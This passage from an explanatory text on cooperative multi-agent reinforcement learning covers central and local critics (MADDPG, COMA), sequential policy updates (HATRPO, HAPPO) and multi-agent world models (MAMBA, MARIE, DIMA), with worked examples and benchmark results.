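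The drawback of near-greedy exploration is that it rarely tries joint actions in which several agents change their current choices at once. If both agents in Son and colleagues' game favour B and each chooses at random a tenth of the time, they both try A in only about one round in 900. Nearly every time one agent tries A, the other does not, and they receive −12.

Tao and colleagues keep the monotonic function but use it several times. In the matrix with payoffs of 8 for two As, 3 for two Bs, 5 for two Cs, −12 for only one A, and 0 otherwise, the agents may settle on the 5 in the first round. The algorithm then subtracts 5 from every estimated payoff and replaces negative results with 0, which leaves 3 for two As and 0 everywhere else. A monotonic function can represent these values perfectly, so the agents find the 8 in the second round. The process stops when a round brings no improvement.

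To choose an action this way, the agents need the previous round's joint action and an estimate of its joint value. The method as described therefore requires them to share information while they act. VDN and QMIX do not require this.

In a predator-prey task with eight agents, all the methods did well when there was no penalty for catching a prey alone. At a penalty of 5, the older methods mostly learned to avoid catching prey, and the multi-round method did best. Its lead was smaller on SMAC, where it was among the best methods on six scenarios, compared with four for the runner-up and three for QMIX. Tao and colleagues explain that SMAC is close to monotonic because one unit's action at a single step rarely changes the outcome of a battle much. High SMAC scores are therefore weak evidence that a method can handle tasks like the payoff matrix.

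They also generated random games in which only a few joint actions give a positive reward and an agent that deviates from one of them causes a large loss. With three agents and five actions each, 5 of the 125 joint actions give a positive reward, and the multi-round method always found the best one. With five agents and five actions each, 5 of 3,125 do, and the multi-round method usually found the best one, while the other methods rarely received a positive reward. With five agents and eight actions each, only 8 of 32,768 do. The multi-round method still did better than the others, but the agents found rewarding joint actions too rarely for it to learn reliably.

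## Training with critics that see every agent's action

Value factorisation restricts the form of the team's value because each agent has to choose its action from its own part of that value. *Actor-critic* methods avoid this restriction by separating acting from evaluating. Each agent chooses actions with its own policy, called the actor. A critic scores those actions but is needed only during training, so it can take every agent's action as input and combine them in any way.

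### How a critic trains a policy

A policy network has adjustable parameters $\theta_i$. After agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ with history $h_i$, training shifts the parameters in proportion to

$$\hat g_i = Q\;\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i|h_i).$$

The second factor is the direction that makes $a_i$ more likely, and the critic's value $Q$ sets how far to move. Actions with high values therefore become more likely relative to those with low values. The critic learns much as in Q-learning, except that its target uses the next actions the current policies would choose instead of the highest-valued ones.

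Designers usually subtract a *baseline* $b$ from $Q$, such as the average value of the situation, so that better-than-average actions get positive scores and worse ones get negative scores. If $b$ doesn't depend on $a_i$, it leaves the average step unchanged, because an agent's action probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i|h_i)\, b\,\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i|h_i) = b\,\nabla_{\theta_i} \sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i|h_i) = b\,\nabla_{\theta_i} 1 = 0.$$

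A good baseline can still make the individual steps much less erratic.

A *local* critic estimates $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$ from one agent's history and action, while a *central* critic estimates $Q(h,a_1,\dots,a_n)$ from the histories and actions of all agents.

### MADDPG: a central critic for each agent

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced MADDPG, which gives each agent its own central critic so that agents can have different or even opposed rewards. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution in Cooperative Multi-Agent* (2024) points out that one shared critic is enough in a fully cooperative task.

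The policies are deterministic. Agent $i$'s policy $\mu_i$ turns its observation $o_i$ into one specific action, such as a direction and force of movement. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents act, with some random noise added for exploration, and a replay buffer stores everyone's observations, actions and rewards.
2. For a batch of stored transitions, the algorithm works out what slowly updated copies of all the policies would do next, and computes the target $y = r_i + \gamma\,Q_i(o'_1,\dots,o'_n,a'_1,\dots,a'_n)$.
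3. It moves agent $i$'s critic towards $y$.
4. It replaces agent $i$'s stored action with the one its current policy would choose, keeps the partners' stored actions, and adjusts the policy in the direction in which the critic's value rises.

Old transitions can mislead an independent learner because they reflect what its partners used to do. MADDPG's critic takes the partners' actions as inputs, so an old transition remains a correct example of what that joint action leads to. Old transitions can still cause problems in step 4, which tunes each policy to the actions its partners took when the buffer recorded them. The buffer in these experiments held a million samples, so those actions could be old.

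Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG in a simple two-dimensional world. One task, which Saberi Khomami and Vassileva later used, paired a speaker with a listener. After 25,000 episodes, listeners trained with MADDPG reached the target landmark 84.0% of the time. Listeners trained with DDPG, the single-agent algorithm that MADDPG extends, reached it 32.0% of the time, the best result among five methods without central critics. They learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks. Lowe and colleagues suspect that the training signal was inconsistent, because a speaker that names the right colour still loses reward if the listener goes the wrong way.

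MADDPG's gains over DDPG were smaller on other tasks. When three agents had to cover three landmarks without bumping into one another, MADDPG agents collided 0.209 times per episode, compared with 0.375 for DDPG agents. With six agents, MADDPG reduced collisions only from 1.585 to 1.366, and the agents were almost as far from the landmarks as with DDPG. In a chase where the prey was 30% faster than the predators, MADDPG predators touched DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, compared with 9.4 for DDPG predators. Against MADDPG prey, MADDPG predators averaged 11.0 touches and DDPG predators 10.3. When that prey was twice as fast as the predators, the DDPG predators did better. The navigation and chase results come from only three training runs each.

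MADDPG's critics also see every agent's observations, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of seeing actions. In the speaker task, the listener's critic receives the target's colour directly, which may matter more than seeing the speaker's actions.

Step 2 requires access to the partners' policies. Lowe and colleagues also tried a version in which each agent instead fits an approximate model of its partners' policies to their recorded behaviour. Agents trained this way learned the speaker task just as well, although the speaker's model of the listener was quite inaccurate.

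According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), newer methods often perform better than MADDPG, so few people still use it, but central critics have become common.

### COMA: what if this agent had acted differently?

When a team shares one reward, a central critic's score mixes each agent's contribution with everyone else's. Suppose tipping the box carries no penalty, so the two robots earn 1 if both lift and 0 otherwise. If each independently lifts half the time, their average reward is 0.25. When the first robot lifts while its partner waits, they earn 0, and subtracting the average as a baseline gives the lift a score of −0.25, even though no action by the first robot could have raised the box in that round.

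Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proposed a baseline that deals with this. Their method, COMA, compares the joint action with what the team could have expected if agent $i$ had drawn its action afresh from its policy while its partners did the same as before:

$$A_i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{b}\pi_i(b|h_i)\,Q(s,b,a_{-i})$$

If the partner waits, the first robot's lift scores 0 − 0 = 0. If the partner also lifts, the first robot's lift scores 1 − (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.5. The baseline depends on the partners' actions but not on agent $i$'s own, so subtracting it leaves the average step unchanged.

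The idea comes from *difference rewards*, which compare the team's reward with the reward it would have received if one agent had taken a default action. Computing these usually takes extra simulations, and someone has to pick the default. COMA gets its comparison from the critic, a network that takes the partners' actions as inputs and outputs one value for each of agent $i$'s actions, so a single pass gives every term in the sum. For five agents with ten actions each, the network needs ten outputs instead of one for each of the 100,000 joint actions.

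Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the original StarCraft, where each unit could see only as far as it could shoot. They also tested versions of COMA that lacked some of its parts, with 35 trials each. The table gives the average percentage of battles won at the end of training.

| Battle | Best local critic | Central critic: state only | Central critic: state and joint action | COMA | Hand-written rule |
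|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 67 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 | 36 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

The hand-written rule makes the units run into range and attack one enemy at a time. It beat COMA's average in the hardest battle.

With three marines, nearly all of COMA's advantage over local critics came from giving the critic the full state, and adding the joint action made no difference. In the other battles, the state added 4 to 9 points, the joint action another 3 to 11, and the counterfactual baseline a further 6 to 10. Many neighbouring figures have overlapping confidence intervals, so this split is approximate. Still, a central critic that took in all the actions helped fairly little without COMA's baseline.

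### The same gradient on average

In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) proved that central and local critics push the agents' policies in the same direction on average, provided both kinds of critic work from histories and have learned accurate values for the current policies. After COMA and MADDPG, researchers had commonly assumed that central critics improve cooperation and stabilise training.

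To see why, fix agent $i$'s history and action. The direction $\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i|h_i)$ depends on nothing else. The central critic's score varies with what the partners have seen and done, and over many samples the policy moves in proportion to the average of those scores:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(h,a)\;\big|\;h_i,a_i\,\big] = Q_i(h_i,a_i).$$

A local critic learns the right-hand side. Agent $i$ has to act without knowing what its partners will do, so averaging over their actions is unavoidable. A local critic does this averaging while learning its values, whereas with a central critic it happens in the policy updates.

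Leaving it until then makes the updates noisier. The difference in variance between the two kinds of step is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_i^{\text{central}}) - \mathrm{Var}(\hat g_i^{\text{local}}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Var}\big(Q(h,a)\,\big|\,h_i,a_i\big)\;\big\|\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i|h_i)\big\|^2\Big],$$

which can't be negative. When the second robot lifts half the time, the central critic scores the first robot's lift at 1 or 0, while the local critic always scores it at 0.5. To compare whole steps, let the adjustable parameter be the first robot's probability of lifting, currently 0.5. Then $\nabla\log\pi$ is 2 for lifting and −2 for waiting, and every method in the table produces an average step of 0.5.

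| Score for the first robot's lift | Partner lifts | Partner waits | Variance of one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central critic, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Central critic minus the average reward | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| COMA | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Local critic, no baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Local critic minus the average reward | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

COMA's baseline removes two thirds of the central critic's variance here, which only lowers it to that of a local critic without a baseline.

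The partners' observations are a second source of variance. For example, suppose two agents each see a random bit and must guess the other's. They earn 10 if both are right, −10 if both are wrong and 0 otherwise. A central critic knows both bits, so its scores vary between 10, 0 and −10. A local critic scores every guess 0, which is the expected reward for an agent that can't see the other's bit.

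Lowe and colleagues argued that central critics should reduce variance. In their example, $N$ agents choose 0 or 1 at random and earn 1 only if all of them choose 1. A single sample then points the policies in the right direction with probability $0.5^N$, or about one in 1,000 for ten agents. But an accurate central critic in this game reproduces the reward, so the probability stays the same. An accurate local critic gives each choice of 1 a small positive score, so nearly every sample points the right way. With ten agents, however, the local critic must first learn this score, about 0.002, from successes that happen about once in 1,000 rounds.

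Because the averages are equal, a central critic doesn't prevent relative overgeneralisation. In the climbing game, it can learn the whole payoff table, including the 11. But while agent B chooses at random, A's updates still average over B's actions and so favour A's third action. Lyu and colleagues trained both kinds of critic on the game 50 times, and both led the agents to choose their third actions. A single controller that chose both actions always found the joint action with a payoff of 11.

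Joint-action learners had the same problem with their joint tables. The theorem doesn't cover MADDPG, because MADDPG learns from old data, but its policy updates also average over the partners' recorded actions.

### What happened in practice

Lyu and colleagues compared the two kinds of critic on a wide range of tasks, mostly with 20 runs per method. The results were about the same on most tasks, including SMAC, a chase task and a small box-pushing task. Where the results differed, the local critics usually did better or trained more reliably.

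One such task was Dec-Tiger, in which two agents face two doors with a tiger behind one of them. Each time they listen, the team loses 2 points and each agent hears which side the tiger is on, with 85% accuracy. If both agents open the safe door they earn 20, if both open the tiger's door they lose 50, and if they open different doors they lose 100. Agents with central critics gave up listening and opened an agreed door immediately, which averages −15. Listening twice before each agent opens the door it believes is safe does slightly worse, averaging about −16, because they open different doors a quarter of the time. To do better, they have to keep listening when the evidence is mixed, which is hard to learn while the partner's policy keeps changing. Agents with local critics did better.

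In a maze where agents earned rewards for visiting new cells, the best plan was to take different paths, but agents with central critics both took the longer one. In another task, agents had to catch a moving target at the same time, and the gap between the methods grew with the size of the grid. A larger grid allows more combinations of observations, which adds variance to the central critic's scores.

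Neither kind of critic helped when two agents could push a box to a nearby goal for 10 points or a distant one for 100. With both methods, the agents learned to choose the nearby goal. Pushing the box took both agents, so as long as one wouldn't push it to the distant goal, the other earned more by pushing it to the nearby one.

Central critics may still help despite these results, because the theorem assumes accurate values and real critics have to learn them. A local critic learns from the same noisy, drifting rewards as any independent learner. The immediate reward for a joint action is much more predictable, so a central critic's estimates can be closer to the truth at any given point in training. Lyu and colleagues describe a trade-off between the errors of local critics and the noisier updates of central ones. They expect central critics to do well with a moderate number of agents,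 but the inputs and the variance both grow with the number of agents. If a task can't be simulated, a central critic may not be an option.

### Critics that see only the state

Many central critics, including the main version of COMA, take in the true state of the environment instead of the agents' histories. The state is usually much more compact, so its values are easier to learn. But Lyu, Baisero and colleagues proved in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that even accurate critics of this kind can push policies in the wrong direction.

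A state-only critic can't distinguish well-informed agents from uninformed ones. In Dec-Tiger, suppose that the agents listen twice and then open the door that seems safer. The state is the tiger's position, and for either position the critic gives listening a value of about −18.2, averaged over everything the agents might have heard. If both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, they are almost certain to earn 20 after listening again, so listening has a true value of about 18. (Lyu and colleagues give 19.93, which leaves out the cost of listening.) The critic still assigns −18.2, so it can't reward the agents for having gathered information.

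A critic that takes in both the histories and the state avoids this bias. In theory its updates are the noisiest, because the state also varies while the agent's own history stays the same. But in the experiments it matched or beat the other central critics on most tasks, with a clear lead in a predator-prey task. Lyu and colleagues recommend it as the default for an unfamiliar task.

State-only critics did best in most of the SMAC battles tested with COMA. A unit in SMAC sees everything within a certain range, and what lies beyond rarely affects its best action, so it has little need to remember or investigate. The bias is therefore small, and the compact input is an advantage. Good results on SMAC are weak evidence of how these critics perform when agents have to gather information. A state-only critic also helped by accident in the task with the two goals, where agents trained with it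 learned to push the box to the distant goal.

### Updating one agent at a time

Updates that would each improve the team's reward on their own can reduce it when made together. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two agents each choose a random number and the team's reward is the product. The numbers average −0.25 for the first agent and 0.25 for the second, so the average reward is −0.0625. The first agent should raise its average because its partner's is positive, and the second should lower its own because its partner's is negative.

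Suppose each agent may move its average by up to 1, as the limit in their example allows. If both move at once, they reach 0.75 and −0.75, and the reward falls to −0.5625. If the first moves to 0.75 and the second then takes this into account, the second raises its average to 1.25 instead, and the reward becomes about 0.94.

Kuba and colleagues turn this into a general method by splitting up the team's *advantage*, the amount by which a joint action beats the team's average. Put the agents in any order. Write $Q^{1:m}$ for the expected return when the first $m$ agents take given actions and the rest follow their current policies. Agent $m$'s share is the change that its action makes, given the actions of the agents before it:

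$$A(s,a_1,\dots,a_n) = \sum_{m=1}^{n}\Big[\,Q^{1:m}(s,a_1,\dots,a_m) - Q^{1:m-1}(s,a_1,\dots,a_{m-1})\,\Big]$$

When the shares are added, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the value of the joint action minus the average. If both box robots lift half the time and there is no penalty, the average is 0.25. When the first robot lifts, the expected reward rises to 0.5, so its share is 0.25. When the second lifts too, the reward rises to 1, so its share is 0.5. The shares add up to 0.75, which is 1 minus the average of 0.25. Unlike VDN and QMIX, this split doesn't restrict the team's value, because each agent's share may depend on what the earlier agents did.

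In the resulting algorithm, the agents update their policies one at a time, in a new random order each round. Each agent maximises its own share, given the updated policies of those before it, minus a penalty for moving far from its old policy. An agent can always get zero by keeping its old policy, so no agent's update can make the total negative. Kuba and colleagues prove that the team's return therefore never falls from one round to the next, and that the policies approach Nash equilibria.

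The guarantee is limited in practice because it assumes exact advantages for every state and joint action, and policies that see the full state. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a largest advantage of 1, the penalty is 1,520 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, which allows only very small steps. A Nash equilibrium also may not be the best one, so a team in the climbing game can still get stuck on the pair of second actions.

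Two practical versions approximate the algorithm. HATRPO (heterogeneous-agent trust region policy optimisation) replaces the penalty with a limit on the average divergence, and HAPPO uses PPO's clipping instead. Both need only one estimate $\hat A$ of the joint advantage. When agent $m$ updates, they multiply that estimate by how much more or less likely the earlier agents have become to take their recorded actions:

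$$\hat A(s,a)\prod_{j<m}\frac{\pi_j^{\text{new}}(a_j|s)}{\pi_j^{\text{old}}(a_j|s)}$$

If the first robot raises its probability of lifting from 0.5 to 0.6, the rounds in which it lifted get a weight of 1.2 and the rest get 0.8. The second robot's estimate of the average reward for lifting then rises from 0.5 to 0.6 without any new data. These weights are multiplied together across agents, so in large teams they can vary as widely as the importance weights for old experience.

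Kuba and colleagues compared HATRPO and HAPPO with MAPPO on three SMAC maps, where all the methods won every battle by the end of training. They then tested the algorithms on simulated robots whose body parts, such as a spider's legs, are separate agents. HATRPO usually did best, and both it and HAPPO beat MAPPO, independent PPO and MADDPG on every robot task, by a margin that grew with the number of agents.

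Updating in sequence may not be the whole reason, because MAPPO and independent PPO used one shared policy for all the body parts in these tests, while HATRPO and HAPPO trained a separate one for each. Kuba and colleagues give an example in which sharing a policy greatly reduces the reward. A team earns 1 only if one particular half of the agents chooses 0 and the other half chooses 1, or the reverse. Separate policies can earn 1 every time, but a shared policy with no input that distinguishes the agents does best by choosing at random, which earns an average of 0.5 with two agents and only about 0.002 with ten. Giving the network each agent's identity as an input, as COMA does, would remove this particular problem.

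The Multi-Agent Transformer, which Wen, Kuba and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the same decomposition both to choose actions and to update policies. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, outputs the agents' actions one at a time, and each action can depend on those before it. In the climbing game, B would know whether A had chosen its first action, so it could match that choice without risking the −30. However, the agents need a central program or a fast communication channel whenever they act.

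## Learning a model of how joint actions change the world

A *world model* predicts the next state and the reward that follow a joint action. Unlike joint values and central critics, these predictions don't depend on what the agents will do afterwards, which changes with every policy update. The agents can train on the predictions instead of acting in the real environment every time.

*Building Better Multi-Agent Systems* (Cavolowsky, 2025) gives the example of two quadcopters carrying a heavy load together. The air each pushes down disturbs the other, and they have to synchronise their lift to keep the load steady. Engineers would struggle to write equations for all this by hand, so learning a model from data is attractive.

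### The imagination loop

Training repeats five steps:

1. The agents act in the real environment, and a buffer stores each state, joint action, reward and next state.
2. The algorithm fits a model $\hat P(s'|s,a_1,\dots,a_n)$ to the stored transitions by making the next states that really occurred as probable as possible. It also fits a predictor of the reward.
3. Starting from a stored state, the agents' current policies choose actions, and the model predicts the reward and the next state. Repeating this for a fixed number of steps, the *horizon*, produces an *imagined trajectory*.
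4. The algorithm improves the policies on many imagined trajectories. A critic estimates the rewards that would follow after the horizon.
5. The agents return to the real environment with their improved policies and collect new data.

The loop goes back to Dyna, an early single-agent method that used a learned model to generate hypothetical experience. *Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes MAMBPO, a version for teams that learns one central model from joint actions, while each agent still acts on its own observations.

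In the lift-and-carry task, the value of lifting together rose from 0.18 to 0.81 as the partner became more likely to carry. A model of that task contains only the facts that lifting together raises the box and that carrying together earns a reward of 1, not these values. When the partner's policy improves, the agents can learn the new value from imagined trajectories that use the new policy, without any new rounds in the real world.

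### Why old data stay useful

Suppose the buffer holds 200 rounds in which the first box robot lifted. Its partner lifted in 20% of the first 100 rounds and 90% of the other 100, and it still lifts 90% of the time. The box rose in 20 + 90 = 110 rounds.

A model that uses only the first robot's action estimates that lifting raises the box with probability 110/200 = 0.55, although the current probability is 0.9. It therefore predicts an average reward of about 0.33 for lifting, when the true average is now 0.85. More data collected with the old partner would make this estimate worse.

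A joint model separates the same rounds by the partner's action. The box rose in all 110 rounds where both robots lifted and in none of the 90 where the first robot lifted alone. Since the partner's current policy lifts 90% of the time, the box rises in 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 of the imagined trajectories. If the partner went back to lifting 20% of the time, the model trained on the same 200 rounds would correctly predict that the box rises in 0.2 of them.

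A joint model doesn't need a record of the partners' old action probabilities, which the importance weights for an independent learner's replay buffer require. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Egorov and Shpilman (2022) recommend taking only the starting states from the buffer and using the current policies to choose actions from there.

Those starting states still come from old behaviour. If the partners used to leave boxes by the door and now stack them on shelves, many imagined trajectories will begin with boxes by the door. The model's predictions from there may be correct, but the agents will spend much of their training on situations they no longer meet.

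### Where the predictions fail

The first robot lifted in all 200 rounds of the example. These rounds cover only two of the four joint actions and don't show what happens when the first robot waits, so the robot can't use a model learned from them to decide whether lifting is better than waiting. A neural network will still predict the missing outcomes, as it does with joint values, but its predictions may make waiting look better or worse than it is.

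If the model is too optimistic about an untried joint action, the policies learn to choose it, the agents try it in the real environment, and the new data correct the model. If the model is too pessimistic, the policies avoid the action, so the mistake can last indefinitely. Generating more imagined trajectories doesn't correct the mistake, because they come from the same model.

A model may also predict poorly when agents observe only part of the environment. *Centralized Model and Exploration Policy for Multi-Agent RL* (2021) points out that MAMBPO predicts the next observations from only the current observations and joint action, which may not be enough. It gives an example where a correct prediction requires at least the last 10 joint observations and actions.

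Errors also accumulate, because each imagined step starts from the previous prediction. If a model predicts 99% of individual steps correctly and its mistakes are independent, 86% of 15-step trajectories contain no mistake. At 95% accuracy per step, only 46% do.

*Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (2021) derives a limit on how much an agent's return in the model can differ from its real return. For $k$ imagined steps, one part of the limit is

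$$2\,r_{\max}\,k\,\Big(\epsilon_{\text{model}} + \epsilon_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\epsilon_j\Big),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ bounds the error of the model, $\epsilon_i$ bounds the shift in the agent's own policy, and $\epsilon_j$ bounds the error in predicting how agent $j$ will behave. In centralised training, the algorithm has everyone's current policy, so every $\epsilon_j$ can be zero. An agent that has to guess its partners' policies adds a source of error for each of them.

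Another part of the limit covers mismatches that arose before the imagined steps began, such as policy changes since the agents visited the starting state. Each extra imagined step multiplies this part by $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, extending the horizon from 1 step to 15 reduces it by about 13% but multiplies the first part by 15. The limit describes the worst case, but it explains why designers keep imagined trajectories short.

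A change in the environment makes old data wrong for a joint model too. Suppose a gripper wears out after those 110 successful joint lifts, and only half of new attempts succeed. After another 110 attempts, a model that counts all the data equally estimates a success rate of 75%. Discarding the older half would give a better estimate. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva mention single-agent work that treats such changes as shifts in a hidden context and tries to preserve behaviour that may become useful again.

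Even with a perfect model, the agents still need a way to choose their actions. If they improve their policies separately on imagined rounds, as in all the methods below, each agent still averages over its partner's current behaviour. Relative overgeneralisation therefore remains a problem, as it does with central critics.

### MAMBA: local predictions with messages

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* explains that a model of the joint transition function is naturally centralised, because the function takes in every agent's action. The alternative is to predict each agent's observations separately. These local models avoid the huge joint action space, but the dynamics they learn change whenever the other agents' behaviour changes. Several designs try to combine the advantages of both by making local predictions from shared information.

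Egorov and Shpilman's MAMBA extends DreamerV2, a single-agent method that predicts compact codes instead of full observations. Each agent $i$ keeps a memory $h^i$ and a code $z^i$ that describes its current situation. One prediction works as follows:

1. Every agent shares its latest code and action with the others.
2. A transformer combines these, and each agent uses the result to update its memory.
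3. From its memory, each agent predicts its next code.
4. From its memory and code, it predicts its own observation and reward, and whether its episode ends.

So each local prediction uses every agent's previous action. The code consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each, so it takes 160 bits to send. An extra training term encourages each agent's memory and code to reflect mainly its own last action, which makes it safer to predict the agents' codes separately. Predicting them one after another would be more consistent, but Egorov and Shpilman considered it too slow.

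The agents must still run the model and exchange codes after training. In large environments, they can limit this exchange to their neighbours. The codes describe the sender's situation truthfully regardless of the reward, so the method doesn't suit tasks where competitors could listen in.

Egorov and Shpilman gave MAMBA and the methods they compared it with only 100,000 to 500,000 steps on SMAC, depending on the map's difficulty. MAMBA beat MAPPO, COMA, QMIX and two methods with learned communication on all eight maps they show. It played almost perfectly on the easy maps and won nearly half its battles on the very hard ones. MAPPO can solve these maps with far more data, so MAMBA's advantage is that it learns faster. MAMBA's agents also exchange messages, which MAPPO's can't, but the two communication methods learned more slowly than MAPPO, so messages alone don't explain MAMBA's lead.

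In Flatland, a simulation of trains on a rail network, MAMBA's advantage shrank as the number of trains grew. The baseline was the winning reinforcement learning entry from a 2020 competition. With 5 trains, MAMBA did well after 300,000 steps, while the baseline needed more. With 10 trains, MAMBA was still clearly ahead after 1 million steps. With 15, it learned more slowly than the baseline and only reached a comparable level after 1.5 million steps. Egorov and Shpilman suspect that denser traffic calls for a more expressive model and more data to train it.

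### MARIE: a shared summary during training

*Decentralized Transformers with Centralized Aggregation are Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent World Models* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced MARIE, a world model that compresses each agent's observation into a short sequence of symbols. At each step, one network combines all the agents' symbols and actions into a separate summary for each agent. A transformer then predicts each agent's next symbols from that agent's own history and summaries. The policies act on observations rather than on the model's internal memory, so the agents don't need the model after training.

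The table shows the median percentage of battles won over four runs, after 100,000 steps on the first five maps, 200,000 on the sixth and 400,000 on the last.

| SMAC map | MARIE | MAMBA | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stalkers against 3 zealots | 99.5 | 92.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 stalkers against 4 zealots | 63.6 | 27.7 | 0 |
| 8 marines on each side | 89.1 | 65.0 | 77.3 |
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots on each side | 81.8 | 69.1 | 31.3 |
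| MMM (three types of unit) | 25.0 | 45.0 | 4.7 |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 88.6 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Corridor | 47.1 | 21.1 | 0 |

MARIE had the best result, or tied for it, on 12 of the 13 maps tested. The exception was MMM, where even QPLEX, which has no world model, beat it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that short-term reactions are enough for that battle. Some of the other results varied widely between runs. In the battle against five zealots, the standard deviation was 39 percentage points, so at least one of the four runs must have gone much worse than the median.

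They also tested two changes to the design on several maps. The first replaced the local predictions with a single model of all agents' observations and actions. It did about as well as MARIE with two agents but learned much more slowly with more than three. It also had at least four times as many parameters and took more than twice as long to train. So conditioning on the whole joint action isn't enough if the network has to learn everything about the team at once.

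The second change removed the summaries, so each agent predicted from only its own history. This made little difference with three agents, but the win rate dropped noticeably in larger teams. This is some of the most direct evidence that a world model benefits from information about the other agents. However, the summaries contain the others' observations as well as their actions, so we can't tell from this test which of the two mattered.

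### DIMA: revealing one action at a time

*Revisiting Multi-Agent World Modeling from a Diffusion-Inspired Perspective* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) returns to predicting the state of the whole environment. Its method, DIMA, uses a *diffusion model*, the kind of network behind many image generators. During training, the network receives real data with random noise added and learns to remove the noise. To generate something new, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in several steps.

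DIMA takes in one agent's action per step, whereas an ordinary joint diffusion model would take in all the agents' actions at every step. Before either box robot's action is known, the box could rise, tip or stay flat. Knowing that the first robot lifts rules out the box staying flat, and knowing that the second robot also lifts shows that the box will rise. Each action reduces the uncertainty about the next state, as each step that removes noise in a diffusion model does.

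Write $s'^{(n)}$ for a next state buried in noise, $s'^{(0)} = s'$ for the clean one, and $s'^{(k)}$ for the stages between. DIMA assumes that the joint transition function breaks up into

$$P(s',s'^{(1)},\dots,s'^{(n)}\,|\,s,a_1,\dots,a_n) = p(s'^{(n)})\prod_{k=1}^{n} p(s'^{(k-1)}\,|\,s'^{(k)},a_k,s).$$

The product starts with agent $n$'s action, at the highest noise level, and ends with agent 1's. Zhang and colleagues use this assumption to derive a lower bound on the log-probability of the true next state. Training then means making each cleaning step as accurate as possible.

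The agents act simultaneously, so the order in which the model takes in their actions shouldn't affect the prediction. During training, the algorithm therefore picks a stored transition, a random noise level $\sigma$ and a random agent $k$. It adds noise to the true next state and trains the network $D_\theta$ to recover it:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,D_\theta(s'+\sigma\varepsilon;\;\sigma,\,s,\,a_k) - s'\,\big\|^2$$

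Here $\varepsilon$ is standard random noise. The network also receives the two preceding states and joint actions, which the formula leaves out.

With this loss, the partners' old behaviour could still influence the network's predictions. When the noise is strong, the noisy state contains almost no information about the outcome, and the network receives only one agent's current action. Its best prediction is then the average outcome over the partner's actions in the stored data. With the 200 rounds from the earlier example, it would first predict that the first robot's lift raises the box to 55% of its full height. Later steps take in the partner's action and have to correct this prediction. None of the reported experiments isolates the influence of the partners' old behaviour.

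For policy training, DIMA adds a transformer and a decoder. The transformer predicts the reward and the end of the episode from the states and joint actions, and the decoder turns each predicted state into the agents' separate observations. The policies receive only these observations, while the critic receives the whole state. On the simulated robots, each round of training collects 200 real steps and generates at least 600 imagined trajectories of 15 steps each, or at least 9,000 steps in total.

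| | What the model predicts | How the other agents' actions enter | What the agents need when they act |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAMBA | Each agent's code, observation and reward | Through shared codes and actions | The model and messages |
| MARIE | Each agent's observation and reward | Through a summary for each agent | Their own observations |
| DIMA | The state of the environment and the team's reward | One at a time during denoising | Their own observations |

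### How well DIMA did

Zhang and colleagues tested DIMA on multi-agent MuJoCo, in which several agents control different joints of one simulated robot, and on four tasks for a pair of simulated hands, each with 26 degrees of freedom. They used 1 million real steps for MuJoCo and 300,000 for the hand tasks. They ran each method four times per task, and all the model-based methods used a horizon of 15. The table gives average final returns. Its last column shows the best result among three methods without a world model: MAPPO, HAPPO and HASAC, which reuses stored experience.

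| Task | DIMA | MARIE | MAMBA | Best without a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 agents | 4,881 | 4,471 | 1,314 | 1,716 |
| Ant, 4 agents | 4,766 | 1,173 | 1,618 | 1,917 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 agents | 6,370 | 4,045 | 2,813 | 3,196 |
| HalfCheetah, 3 agents | 6,175 | 2,380 | 3,029 | 3,402 |
| HalfCheetah, 6 agents | 5,643 | 1,738 | 1,848 | 2,939 |
| Walker, 2 agents | 3,329 | 2,822 | 124 | 1,135 |
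| Walker, 3 agents | 4,084 | 604 | 466 | 1,004 |
| Hands, door opening inward | 290 | not tested | 225 | 246 |
| Hands, door opening outward | 367 | not tested | 177 | 222 |

DIMA also scored highest on the other two hand tasks, which involved a pen cap and a bottle cap. It scored 260 on one, compared with 211 for the next best method, and 24 on the other, compared with 4 for the next best. MARIE ran out of memory on the hand tasks.

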